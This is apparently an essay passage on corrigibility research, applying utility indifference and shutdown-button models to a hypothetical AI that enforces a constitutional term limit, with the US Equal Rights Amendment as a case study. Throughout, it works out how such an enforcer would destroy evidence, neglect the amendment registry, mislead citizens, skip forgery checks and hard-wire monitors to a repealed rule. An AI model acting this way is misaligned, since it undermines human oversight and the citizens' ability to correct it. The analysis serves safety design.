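Nobody appears to have published work applying utility indifference to law or to a constitution. Ghoroghi's constitution for building agents covers a similar subject, but its verifier blocks forbidden commands regardless of the agents' inclinations. Ghoroghi contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, which shapes a single model's inclinations before deployment. Utility indifference also works on inclinations, so it would suit an enforcer that has to use judgement rather than just check each command.

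*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares meta-principles to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, the rules a legal system uses to identify and change its other rules. An amendment clause is a secondary rule. According to the paper, it is unclear how to put meta-principles into AI models with current approaches. Utility indifference would be one small part of the answer, because it would make a system willing to let a secondary rule operate.

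The paper also points out that formal amendment is only one way constitutional law changes. The US Supreme Court also makes constitutional law, though it would say it was applying the existing text. If the republic's designers attached the compensation only to formal amendments, the enforcer would not be indifferent to court rulings that reinterpreted the two-term limit.

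## What counts as an amendment

The compensation formula depends on A, the event of ratification, and the examples so far have assumed that everyone knows whether A has happened. That is reasonable for a shutdown button, which a sensor can monitor, but ratification is a legal fact that lawyers can dispute for decades. A designer has to specify which step of the amendment procedure makes A true, who decides whether that step has taken place, and which rule the enforcer applies while that is disputed.

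Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event by an indicator variable, a function that gives every complete history of the agent's observations and actions a number from 0 to 1. The number is 1 if the event definitely happened in that history, 0 if it definitely didn't, and in between if the history doesn't settle whether it happened. A working button produces only ones and zeros, but ratification can produce values in between, because an enforcer could read every ballot and every document and still not know whether an amendment was valid.

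### Why the enforcer must be able to observe the event

The obvious definition makes A true whenever the amendment is legally valid and leaves the enforcer to judge validity for itself. Soares and colleagues assume that the agent observes the outcome before it takes its second action, and this definition violates that assumption. They don't discuss what happens without it, but we can work that out from their formula.

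Suppose the probability of ratification is 0.4 and the enforcer's only evidence will be an archive of voting records that is right nine times in ten. Under the original rule, refusing a third-term candidate is worth 100 points and admitting one is worth 90. Under the amended rule, admitting one is worth 60 points and refusing one is worth 50. When the archive indicates ratification, the enforcer puts the probability of ratification at about 0.86 and admits the candidate. When it indicates no ratification, the probability is about 0.07 and the enforcer refuses.

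The indifferent enforcer ranks its actions by expected U0 given not-A. With the archive in place, this value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99. If the enforcer disables the archive before the vote, its probability for A stays at 0.4, it refuses every third-term candidate, and expected U0 given not-A rises to 100. It will then wrongly refuse candidates if the amendment passes, but the compensation exactly offsets that loss. The enforcer therefore ranks destroying this evidence one point above leaving the archive in place.

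This motive disappears if A is something the enforcer observes with certainty, such as an entry in the official register or a judgment of the constitutional court. Not-A then means that no entry or judgment exists, so the enforcer never admits a candidate by mistake and gains nothing from a missing archive. But the observable event can differ from the legal fact. An official might refuse to register a valid amendment or register an invalid one, and the enforcer has no motive to check.

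Several observable events in the republic's procedure could count as the amendment. A successful proposal in the legislature comes too early, since the voters may still reject it. The referendum result is closer to what the citizens decided, but somebody has to count the ballots and hear complaints. Publication is the easiest to observe, but it lets whoever keeps the register delay the amendment. A court judgment can settle disputes about all the earlier steps, though it may take years.

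### The Equal Rights Amendment

Article V of the US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in Congress and ratification by three-fourths of the states, and Congress must choose whether state legislatures or state conventions will vote on an amendment. Article V does not specify how to track ratifications. *State of Illinois and State of Nevada v. David Ferriero*, a 2023 opinion from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the confusion that followed. In 1797 Congress was still asking the president to find out whether certain states had ratified the Eleventh Amendment, although enough states had approved it two years earlier. In 1818 Congress created an official duty to certify and publish amendments. Since 1984 that duty has belonged to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives.

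Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would guarantee equal rights regardless of sex, in March 1972. It set a seven-year deadline for ratification, but put the deadline in the introductory clause of its resolution, not in the amendment's text. By 1977, 35 states had ratified, three short of the 38 required. Congress then extended the deadline to June 30, 1982, by votes of 233 to 189 in the House and 60 to 36 in the Senate (Shimabukuro, 2023, *The Equal Rights Amendment*). Neither vote reached two-thirds. No further state ratified in time. Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified in 2017, 2018 and 2020 on the premise that they could disregard the deadline.

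Nebraska, Tennessee, Idaho and Kentucky voted in the 1970s to rescind their ratifications of the Equal Rights Amendment, and South Dakota resolved that its ratification would lapse with the original deadline. Bomboy (2026), in *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment*, counts all five as rescissions and describes their validity as unresolved.

The Justice Department's lawyers advised in January 2020 that the Equal Rights Amendment had expired, and the Archivist declined to certify it. Virginia, Illinois and Nevada sued. The district court held that an amendment becomes law when enough states ratify it and that the Archivist's certificate has no legal effect, so the refusal hadn't injured the states. Shimabukuro reports that the court added that the deadline was effective and that the Archivist may check whether a ratification meets it. The D.C. Circuit upheld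 the dismissal on the narrower ground that the states had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to certification.

The Archivist and her deputy again refused to certify the Equal Rights Amendment in December 2024. In *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process*, Shogan and Bosanko (2024) wrote that district and appeals courts had affirmed that the ratification deadline was valid, which overstates what the D.C. Circuit decided. On January 17, 2025, President Biden declared that "the 28th Amendment is the law of the land" (The Washington Times, 2025). He did not ask the Archivist to certify it, and the National Archives did not change its position.

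The courts have continued to reject the ERA. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Vikram Valame's claim against male-only draft registration. It noted that too few states had ratified the ERA by 1982 and that the Archivist had not published or certified it. The second point fits poorly with the district court's view that certification has no legal effect. Valame (2026) then asked the Supreme Court whether Congress may impose changeable conditions that appear in neither the Constitution nor the proposed amendment. The Court declined to hear the case on June 22, 2026 (*Vikram Valame, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump*, 2026), which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

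A Massachusetts judge dismissed a similar case, *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*, on April 21, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. The plaintiffs appealed to the First Circuit and filed their opening brief on August 3, as Marshall (2026) reports in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*. Four days later, the Senate confirmed Bradford Wilson as Archivist, according to the National Archives. Wilson had already told senators he would not certify the ERA. The ERA Coalition, which campaigns for the amendment, objects that his job is only to process the paperwork.

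An AI system enforcing the US Constitution would have reached very different conclusions about the ERA under different definitions of A:

| Definition of A | Has the ERA met it? |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of both houses propose the amendment | Yes, in March 1972 |
| 38 states ratify, at any time | Yes, in January 2020 |
| 38 states ratify and none of them withdraws | No, 33 or 34 remain |
| 38 states ratify before the deadline | No, 35 did |
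| The president declares the amendment valid | Yes, in January 2025 |
| The Archivist certifies the amendment | No |
| A court upholds the amendment | No |

Certification is the easiest of these for a machine to observe, but using it would give one appointed official a veto that the district court says the law does not contain. A court is a better choice because judges hear both sides and give reasons, but it might decline to decide. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how long ratification may reasonably take, since the answer depends on political, social and economic conditions that judges are badly placed to assess. Congress could also change the answer long after the states have voted. A 2023 resolution would have declared the ERA valid despite the deadline, but it received only 51 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on taking it up.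 The definition should therefore date A from the deciding body's decision, so that the enforcer does not have to treat its earlier work as violations.

The republic has less time than the United States has taken over the ERA. If its constitutional court hasn't ruled by the day nominations close, the enforcer must either admit the president as a candidate for a third term or refuse her. Applying the original rule until the court decides is probably the better default for a term limit, even though it lets opponents of the amendment gain from delay. A wrongly refused candidate can stand at the next election, while a president who has wrongly won a third term can put pressure on the judges considering her eligibility. A deadline for the court's ruling would limit the gain from delay.

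### Riggable and unriggable events

The definition of A also affects how much influence the enforcer has over it. In the formal definition that Armstrong and O'Rourke give, an event X is unriggable if, for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′,

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

where I_X^π(h) is the probability of X after history h if the agent follows policy π. A riggable event is one that fails this test. One history and two policies with different probabilities are enough to show that an event is riggable.

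Suppose the republic also lets the enforcer vet candidates for the legislature, which has 150 seats. The amendment needs 100 votes there, and its supporters expect to win 101 seats. If the enforcer reads a vague residence requirement strictly, it disqualifies two of their candidates, opponents win those seats, and the proposal fails by one vote. If it reads the requirement generously, the proposal goes to a referendum.

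Counting the referendum votes would give the enforcer even more direct control. Suppose a million people vote, with 490,000 clear votes in favour, 485,000 clear votes against, and 25,000 ballots with doubtful marks, of which 9,000 seem to favour the amendment and 16,000 to oppose it. If the enforcer rejects every doubtful ballot, the amendment passes by 5,000 votes. If it accepts them all, the amendment fails by 2,000. A loosely drafted election law could make either standard defensible, so the enforcer could decide the result without falsifying anything.

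Ratification can be rigged even if amendments must be validly adopted, because the law tolerates a good deal of influence on voters. In *Preliminaries*, Suber cites a 1970 decision in which New Hampshire's Supreme Court refused to invalidate an amendment merely because publicity about its content and effects was inaccurate. An enforcer could in principle mislead voters and still get a legally valid result.

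Whether an event is riggable also depends on the agent. A president who can intimidate voters can rig a referendum, but the same referendum is unriggable for a system that only reads the register afterwards. The republic can therefore reduce the enforcer's influence by having somebody else count votes and vet legislators. It can't eliminate that influence while the enforcer publishes reports on elections and investigates politicians. Compensation does not require A to be unriggable, though Armstrong and O'Rourke also construct unriggable substitutes from what would have happened under a default policy.

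Taking vote counting away from the enforcer is sensible even if the compensation works perfectly. Indifference removes the enforcer's reason to prefer the standard that defeats the amendment, but doesn't give it a reason to prefer the correct one.

### Amendments to the amendment procedure

The president's supporters could first use the existing procedure to reduce the two-thirds requirement in the legislature to a simple majority, and then pass the three-term rule with 55 per cent of the votes. If A still refers to a two-thirds vote, the enforcer will treat the three-term rule as an attempted evasion and keep refusing third-term candidates, even though the citizens changed the requirement lawfully.

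Suber uses "self-amendment" only for cases like the first step, in which people use an amendment clause to change that same clause. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross objected to this kind of self-reference on logical grounds. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, Suber replies that legal rules are valid or invalid for legal reasons alone, and points out that 47 US states have amended their amendment clauses. He defends H. L. A. Hart's view that basic legal rules are valid because officials and the people accept and use them. An enforcer that tested validity by logic alone might reject changes that courts have never questioned.

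The designer should therefore define A by the procedure in force when the amendment is adopted. The enforcer then needs no separate compensation for the first step if that step affects its score only by making a three-term amendment more likely. Its calculation no longer depends on the probability of A, so it has no reason to defend the two-thirds requirement. It does need compensation if the new procedure would change its score in another way, for example by making the two-term rule harder to police.

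A definition that follows every change in the procedure must also deal with amendments that restrict future amendments. Suppose the citizens pass an amendment that abolishes the term limit and forbids anyone to restore it. Whether the ban is valid depends on which of two kinds of unlimited amending power they have, a distinction Suber takes from Hart. A self-embracing power can change anything, including itself, so it can limit itself irrevocably. A continuing power can change anything except its own future scope, so the ban would be invalid. English law treats Parliament's power as continuing, but Suber knows of no comparable American ruling on amendment clauses.

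The choice matters more with an AI enforcer. Suber notes that no legal rule is absolutely immutable, since revolution is always possible, but a capable enforcer could make revolution much harder. If the constitution doesn't settle the matter, it would be safer to define A assuming that the amending power is continuing. The enforcer would then follow lawful changes to the procedure, including ones that make amendment harder, but would not recognise a change that made further amendment impossible.

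### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions put certain rules beyond amendment. According to Linder's *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?*, the only expressly unamendable provision now in the US Constitution is each state's equal vote in the Senate, which a state can lose only with its own consent. Delegates added this exception on the last working day of the 1787 convention. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three-fourths of the states might abolish the others or take away their equal vote. The delegates rejected his motions to require every state's approval for amendments and to remove the amendment article. They then accepted, without debate, Gouverneur Morris's narrower motion to protect the states' equal vote in the Senate.

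Even this protection might have a gap, because Article V does not expressly protect the sentence that guarantees the equal vote. Suber asks whether an ordinary amendment could repeal that sentence first, so that a later one could change the Senate. He finds little help in the language and good policy arguments on both sides.

If a clause is truly unamendable, a change to it can never count as A, so there is nothing to compensate and the enforcer should uphold the clause. If the clause can lawfully be repealed in two steps, first the protection and then the clause itself, the designer has to treat the repeal of the protection as an ordinary amendment and compensate the enforcer for it. Otherwise, the enforcer will resist the first step for the same reason that the uncompensated enforcer resisted the three-term rule.

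Linder considers whether judges should enforce such limits. The strongest argument against enforcement is that a determined political majority will eventually prevail, and if judges block its amendment, it may call a convention and discard other constitutional protections too. Linder weighs this danger against how unlikely it is and against society's interest in judges who follow the text, and finds that the few relevant cases support enforcement. The danger is probably greater with an AI enforcer because, unlike judges, who retire and change their minds, an enforcer with a fixed U0 would keep blocking the majority for as long as it could.

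### Lawful abolition of term limits

Indifference applies to an amendment regardless of its content. The proof that the probability of ratification drops out works for any U1 that meets the model's conditions, including one that measures how well the enforcer protects a president's right to stay in office for life. If the ruler of the republic gets the votes required to abolish the term limit, the indifferent enforcer will not obstruct the amendment. After ratification, it will stop officials who try to keep the ruler off the ballot. This looks like a serious defect to anyone who values the limit as a protection against dictatorship.

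Rulers often try to extend their time in office by legal means. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. None ignored the constitution outright. Amendment featured in 66 per cent of the attempts, and four other methods in 44 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some incumbents tried more than one method.

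Incumbents who wrote a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted succeeded every time. Asking the courts to reinterpret the term limit failed only once, and delaying elections worked in about two-thirds of cases. Two-thirds of the incumbents who tried to govern through a chosen successor failed. Amendment failed in 40 per cent of cases, usually because of widespread popular resistance.

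If the designer adds court rulings and new constitutions to A, the enforcer becomes indifferent to the methods that, according to these figures, succeeded most often. Whether to add them depends on whether the republic regards them as lawful changes to its rules or as ways to evade those rules. There is a strong case for counting a new constitution that the citizens approve in a fair referendum. The case is much weaker for a ruling by judges whom the president has just appointed, although a definition that accepts any judgment of the constitutional court would include it.

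The figures also weaken the case for relying on a guardian to resist bad amendments. Versteeg and colleagues found that Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to have stopped an evasion attempt, and that courts contributed to 30 per cent of the successful ones. Popular resistance was much more effective, partly because an amendment is a visible event that opponents can organise against. An indifferent enforcer would not interfere with that resistance, because it gains nothing by helping or hindering the protesters. Probably the best argument for letting an AI enforcer resist is that courts fail because presidents can fill them with sympathetic judges, and an AI might be harder to capture. But that is also a reason for caution, since citizens would find it equally hard to overrule such an enforcer when it was wrong.

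In *America's Amoral Constitution*, Richard Albert argues that the US Constitution is neutral about outcomes, and that a lawful choice is legitimate because people made it by the required procedure, whatever its moral quality. He concludes that no principle is inviolable and that every rule can be amended. If an enforcer serves this kind of constitution, it is faithful to it when it is indifferent to the content of amendments. Blocking amendments it judged harmful would add a test that the constitution does not contain.

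But Albert calls these same democratic foundations the greatest threat to the liberal principles that people associate with the Constitution. His account also does not fit every country, since the Colombian court declared an attempted amendment unconstitutional. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins describe term limits as precommitments that restrict a polity's later ability to keep a popular leader. On that view, the republic adopted its limit precisely for times when most voters would want to set it aside.

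A designer could respond by excluding the term limit from the compensation. The enforcer would then resist every attempt to change the limit, whether legitimate or abusive, so the original problem would return.

It would be better to put the extra protection in the amendment procedure. The republic could require a second referendum after the next presidential election, and provide that no change to the term limit benefits the president in office when it passes. The enforcer would remain indifferent to ratification, but ratification would be harder to achieve and less useful to an incumbent. Suber calls this incomplete entrenchment, since it makes a rule harder to change without making it permanent. Its main weakness, he points out, is that a ruler can repeal the special requirements first unless they also apply to their own repeal. Corporate charters usually avoid this by requiring the same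 supermajority to change the supermajority clause, and the republic could likewise require a second referendum to change the second-referendum rule.

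## No reason to keep the amendment procedure working

A second referendum protects the republic only if somebody keeps the voting records in order and citizens are free to campaign. The indifferent enforcer has no motive to help with either, because its expected utility no longer depends on the probability of ratification. It values a procedure that could produce an amendment and one that never will equally, so it prefers whichever takes fewer resources.

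### Neglect

Suppose the enforcer's duties include maintaining the ratification registry, the database in which officials record each vote on an amendment. Maintenance lowers U0 by 1 unit, because it takes computing time that the enforcer could use to catch more evasions of the term limit. The chance of ratification is 0.4 if the enforcer maintains the registry, but only 0.01 if it doesn't, because records go missing and petitions lapse.

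| Amended rule worth | Action | Probability of ratification | Uncompensated enforcer | Indifferent enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Maintain the registry | 0.4 | 83 | 99 |
| 60 | Neglect it | 0.01 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 140 | Maintain the registry | 0.4 | 115 | 99 |
| 140 | Neglect it | 0.01 | 100.4 | 100 |

When the amended rule is worth 60 points, compensation reduces the enforcer's gain from neglecting the registry from 16.6 points to 1, but the enforcer still neglects it. When the amended rule is worth 140, the uncompensated enforcer maintains the registry because it gains points if the amendment passes. Compensation removes that incentive, so the indifferent enforcer lets the registry decay.

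Small savings have the same effect in a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019). An agent runs a car factory, and people can press a button to stop it making petrol cars. Holtman suggests thinking of the button press as a new law against selling them. The agent receives a compensation much like f(a), and at one point it can press the button itself or disable it. It leaves the button alone if tampering lowers that step's output by 1 per cent, but either presses or disables it if tampering raises output by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering uses up substantial resources.

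That remedy suits a button, which keeps working if the agent leaves it alone. But a registry needs maintenance, so neglecting it is both harmful and the option that takes the least effort. The republic could instead make neglect disrupt the enforcer's own work, for example by storing the record of each politician's past terms, which the enforcer needs every day, in the same database as the registry. But the enforcer would then have a reason to maintain only the part of the database it used.

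The enforcer might also dismantle the registry even if it has no incentive to block amendments. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an AI system might find another use for the physical or computing resources of its shutdown button. Carey models a system with a 10 per cent chance of a faulty reward function, and in half of those cases the human loses 50 points. The system receives as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. If avoiding the button reduces its reward by a trivial amount, it accepts shutdown and the human can expect a net gain, but if avoiding the button increases its reward by a trivial amount, no human strategy has a positive expected value.

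A rule that breaks ties in favour of the procedure would not save the registry, since 99 and 100 are not tied. Carey also doubts that such rules suit an agent that is always exactly indifferent to shutdown. Under such a rule, the agent would defer to the human whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

An enforcer that was unsure of its goal would have a reason to maintain the registry. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' corresponding result for shutdown, which is that an agent gains by preserving its off-switch if it is uncertain about its true objective and treats human decisions as evidence about that objective. Suppose the republic's enforcer earned 10 extra points for applying whichever rule the citizens preferred, and thought there was a 0.4 chance that they preferred three terms.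 Without a vote, it would apply the two-term rule and expect to lose 4 points, so it would be better off giving up 1 point to maintain the registry. The indifferent enforcer has no such use for a vote because its U0 is fixed. Uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem, however, since Carey shows that a system with a mistaken reward function can ignore the human's instructions.

### Damage from efficient enforcement

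The enforcer can also harm the procedure as a side effect of doing its main job well, just as its audits could harm a single campaign. Suppose a former president's followers use public meetings to organise the election of a deputy he will control. Limiting meetings to fifty people would raise expected U0 given not-A from 100 to 102. Citizens also debate amendments at these meetings, so the limit would cut the chance of ratification from 0.4 to 0.05, but the enforcer imposes it anyway to gain the 2 points.

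The enforcer could prevent debates while the registry stayed in perfect order. Having another body maintain the registry would not solve this, because no other body can hold the debates that the enforcer has prevented.

Most constitutions protect freedom of assembly, so the designer could have the enforcer score that rule too. The enforcer would then avoid restrictions that clearly broke the law. But many lawful measures have a similar effect, such as strict identity checks on petition signatures or long audits of campaign groups. Each might make the two-term rule slightly easier to enforce, and the enforcer would adopt them all, however hard they made it to propose an amendment.

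### Misinformed citizens and false records

Citizens control the enforcer through amendments only if they know enough to use them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes the equivalent point about shutdown. In its model, an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then obeys or disobeys. Control requires an obedient agent, which always shuts down on request, and a vigilant human, who requests shutdown whenever the available information indicates that continuing would be worse. It also requires caution, meaning that shutdown would not leave the human with negative expected utility.

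Carey and Everitt note that indifferent agents need not have any incentive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, or to make sure they receive correct instructions. They prove that utility indifference can still produce a slightly weaker form of control, in which the agent obeys every request that actually occurs, under four conditions:

1. Whatever the agent does to pursue its normal goal leaves the human vigilant.
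2. Whatever it does for that goal also leaves it able to obey.
3. Each instruction has a positive probability, whatever the agent does.
4. Shutdown never leaves the human with negative expected utility.

The proof assumes that the human is vigilant. Indifference does nothing to ensure this, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human is not vigilant. The human is equally likely to want shutdown or not and, if left alone, requests it exactly when they want it. Manipulating the human helps the agent achieve its normal goal, but the human may then fail to request a shutdown that is needed. The indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys every instruction. The human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

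The republic's enforcer could behave the same way. It might publish a guide to the term limit that deters violations by falsely implying that nobody can change the limit. It would faithfully apply any amendment the citizens ratified, but fewer of them would know they could propose one.

Whether the enforcer benefits from authentic records depends on how the designer defines A. If A is an entry in the official register, a forged entry counts as ratification and the enforcer receives full compensation for it. Checking signatures would lower its score from 100 to 99.5, so it skips the check.

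If A is the legal fact of valid adoption, the enforcer has a motive to check for only one kind of error. Suppose the enforcer cannot disable the archive that is wrong one time in ten. Given not-A, the archive's false reports of ratification reduce expected U0 to 99. A check that exposed all of them but used up half a point of U0 would raise it to 99.5, so the enforcer sets one up before the vote. It would not give up any U0 to set up a search for valid amendments that an official had suppressed, because it plans only for cases in which no valid amendment exists.

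### Decay without sabotage

Real constitutions can become almost impossible to amend even if no one attacks the amendment procedure. Albert (2023), in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution*, calls a constitution constructively unamendable if its text permits amendment but political conditions prevent it. In other cases the barrier is legal, either because the text forbids certain amendments or because a court does, as when the Indian Supreme Court put the constitution's "basic structure" beyond amendment. Albert believes the whole US Constitution is now constructively unamendable. He blames the many points at which states and Congress can block a proposal, extreme polarisation, reverence for the text, long disuse of the amendment clause, and reformers' preference for going to court.

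Albert (2022), in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, counts about 12,000 proposed amendments to the US Constitution, of which 27 succeeded. Fifteen of the 27 date from the first third of the Constitution's history, seven from the second and five from the most recent. The required majorities have not changed, but growth from thirteen states to fifty has made them harder to reach. Albert cites the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon's estimate that the modern equivalent of the original three-quarters requirement would be about 62 per cent, or 31 states instead of 38.

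Albert's word "impossible" may be too strong. A low rate of amendment could also mean that court rulings have met much of the demand for change, and he lists the turn to the courts as both a cause and a consequence of rigidity. But his account of disuse is plausible and applies directly to the republic. The longer a procedure goes unused, the more people assume that it cannot work and stop trying to use it. If the enforcer neglected the registry for a few years, the citizens' own expectations could then keep the procedure out of use.

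Albert expects the American deadlock to end eventually because political conditions change. Between 1913 and 1920 the country adopted four amendments, and some members of Congress then wanted to make the process harder. That kind of recovery requires the procedure to still work when a new majority forms. In the republic, a new majority might have to rebuild the registry and train officials to certify a vote before it could amend anything, and the indifferent enforcer would not give up anything to help.

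### When ratification becomes impossible

The compensation f(a) also becomes undefined if the procedure decays so completely that ratification is impossible. The compensation includes E[U1 | A; a], the average value of the amended rule over all futures with ratification. The enforcer calculates this average by adding up the value of those futures, weighted by probability, and dividing by their total probability. If ratification is impossible, the sum and the total probability are both zero.

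Armstrong's warning about dividing zero by zero corresponds to the opposite case, where ratification is certain, but the division fails in the same way. He thought this might cause errors that depended on the implementation.

Futures with zero probability should add nothing to expected utility, but a program still needs a rule for handling an undefined term. If the program treats the term as zero, the enforcer scores destroying the amendment procedure at 100 points, the same as neglecting it. If the program rejects any action whose value it cannot calculate, the enforcer will avoid destroying the procedure outright but will still let the chance of ratification fall to one in a million.

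A program that keeps using the last compensation it could calculate would have the same weakness as a fixed score. If a court closed a loophole while the amendment procedure was not working, and citizens later restored the procedure, the old compensation would be too small and the enforcer would again have a stake in the vote.

Armstrong's device for randomly blocking the signal, which suits amendments that are certain to pass, does not help when the amendment procedure has stopped working. To keep ratification possible, the device would occasionally have to signal an amendment that nobody had adopted, and the enforcer would then admit a third-term candidate.

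Carey and Everitt's third condition rules out this situation by assuming that each instruction keeps a positive probability. They show that causal indifference, a variant proposed by Jessica Taylor, does not need the condition. A causally indifferent agent considers what would happen if somebody set the instruction to "continue" or to "shut down", and adds up its utility in the two cases regardless of how likely each is. Each case therefore has a defined value, even if it could never occur.

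However, the causally indifferent enforcer would still neglect the registry, because its two cases total 158 points with maintenance (99 + 59) and 160 without it (100 + 60). It would prepare to apply an amendment, but it would not give up any points to help citizens adopt one. Causal indifference also fails in Carey and Everitt's manipulation example.

Neglect is probably a more common danger than undefined compensation. Albert's deadlock is political, so a well-calibrated enforcer would still give a very unlikely amendment a small probability. That probability would reach zero only if the enforcer rounded it down, or if the constitution required approval from a body that no longer existed.

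### Writing upkeep into the enforcer's goal

The designer could add upkeep of the procedure to the rules that U0 scores. If a working registry earns k points, maintaining it is worth 99 + k and neglecting it is worth 100, so any k above 1 is enough as long as upkeep lowers the rest of the score by only 1 point. After ratification the enforcer follows U1, so U1 needs the same clause, or the registry would last only until the first amendment.

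*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent with an off-switch a similar duty. The agent has five utility functions, weighted in order of importance. Preserving access to the switch comes second, after deference to humans and before truthfulness, caution and the ordinary task. The second function equals −|p − p′|, where p is the agent's current estimate of the probability that the switch works and p′ is its estimate after acting. Nayebi proves that, for a single round of interaction, the best policy leaves the estimate unchanged.

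The absolute value in this formula penalises improvement as much as damage. If neglect has left the registry with only a 0.2 chance of recording a valid amendment, repairing it to 0.9 would score −0.7, the same as damaging it from 0.9 to 0.2. This does little harm if the switch works from the start, but the republic also wants its enforcer to repair what is broken. Rewarding the level of p′ instead of penalising changes would give the enforcer a reason to make those repairs.

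It is difficult to decide how large the reward should be. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should do to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and reject "at all costs", since the agent might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. In Holtman's simulation, a visitor offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own compensation term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Each car is worth 2 points, so with a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty would divert resources to guard against remote dangers such as giant meteorites, and would give in to extortion even when the threat was barely credible.

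An extortionist could exploit the republic's enforcer in the same way. Suppose a politician threatens to burn down the registry unless the enforcer admits an unlawful third-term candidate. The enforcer would lose 10 points by admitting the candidate, and it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the threat is serious. If k is 1,000, it expects to lose 20 points by refusing, so it admits the candidate. If k is 5, it expects to lose a tenth of a point by refusing, so it refuses. Any k between 1 and 500 works in this example, so the designer doesn't need to be precise. But if a cyberattack meant that maintenance took 8 points, an enforcer with k set at 5 would abandon the registry.

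The designer also has to define what counts as a working procedure. If U0 rewarded a high probability of ratification, the enforcer would have a stake in the vote again. At one point per percentage point, it would gain 30 points by promoting the amendment enough to raise that probability from 0.4 to 0.7. Rewarding specific tasks, such as publishing entries within a week and testing the backups, is safer because it gives the enforcer no direct interest in the result. However, the enforcer could still maintain the registry perfectly while restricting public meetings so much that there was nothing to record.

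Even a reward for specific tasks gives the enforcer a preference about the procedure itself. Suppose k is 20 and citizens propose replacing the registry with fifty local ones, and maintaining them would take 6 points off the enforcer's score. Its net reward would fall from 19 points to 14, so it would have a reason to resist the change. The designer would have to count this reform as an amendment and compensate the enforcer for it, which was unnecessary when the procedure didn't affect the score.

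### Giving upkeep to a separate institution

The republic could instead have an electoral commission run the registry with its own staff and budget, so the 1-point loss would no longer enter the enforcer's calculation. The commission could also authenticate votes and explain proposed amendments to the public, two jobs the indifferent enforcer has little or no motive to do well.

The enforcer would not attack the commission if doing so took effort and did not increase U0. But it would have no reason to spare the commission's servers if it could use them to catch more violations, just as Carey's system might find another use for its button. The commission therefore needs resources that are hard for the enforcer to take. Holtman's remedy works here because the commission does the maintenance and the enforcer only has to leave the commission alone.

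Separating the commission from the enforcer does not prevent efficient enforcement from damaging the amendment procedure. The commission could keep perfect records while the enforcer's restrictions stopped citizens from organising, so it would need the power to review and suspend those restrictions. An incumbent might also cut the commission's budget or appoint loyal officials to it. The indifferent enforcer would not report this unless U0 rewarded it for reporting. A small reward for reporting faults seems worth including, since it would protect the procedure without giving the enforcer control of it.

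A well-funded commission could still decline through disuse. Albert recalls Thomas Jefferson's proposal that the US Constitution provide for its own revision every nineteen or twenty years, so that each generation could choose its form of government. James Madison worried that frequent amendment would make the Constitution look defective. The republic could hold regular votes on whether to consider amendments, without requiring that any be adopted. Officials would get practice, and citizens would see that the procedure worked. The enforcer would also have less reason to treat ratification as impossible.

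## Sub-agents that keep enforcing the old rule

Regular votes give citizens control only if every system that enforces the constitution acts on the result. The republic's enforcer does much of its work through monitors. It can apply an amendment faithfully itself and still leave monitors running that enforce the repealed rule.

### Monitors hard-wired to two terms

Suppose the enforcer is about to build new monitors that can strike candidates off the ballot. It can make them look up the term limit in the official register at each check, or it can hard-code a limit of two terms. Hard-coded monitors are slightly better at enforcing the original rule, because nobody can trick them with a forged register entry. But if an amendment raises the limit to three, they will keep striking off candidates the constitution now allows. The amendment has a 0.4 probability of being ratified whichever kind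 the enforcer builds.

| Monitors | Expected U0 given not-A | Expected U1 given A | f(a) | Uncompensated enforcer | Indifferent enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendable | 100 | 60 | 40 | 84 | 100 |
| Hard-wired | 101 | 0 | 101 | 60.6 | 101 |

The uncompensated enforcer builds amendable monitors because it counts the harm they prevent if the amendment passes. The indifferent enforcer builds hard-wired ones to gain a single point. The compensation that stops it from obstructing the vote also causes this defect. The uncompensated enforcer would also hard-wire its monitors if the probability of ratification fell below 1 in 61.

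Soares and colleagues describe an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't do so if this lowers its normal utility at all, for example by using a little computing time. This is true even if the shutdown utility function severely penalizes machines that keep running.

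Theorem 6 states this in general. Write v0(a) for expected U0 given not-A after action a, and v1(a) for expected U1 given A. Take two actions, a* and a#, such that

ε = v0(a*) − v0(a#) > 0

δ = v1(a#) − v1(a*) > 0

The agent prefers a*, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. For the monitors, a* is hard-wiring, ε is 1 and δ is 60. The theorem follows from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent ranks its actions by v0 alone.

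### How the compensation refunds the loss

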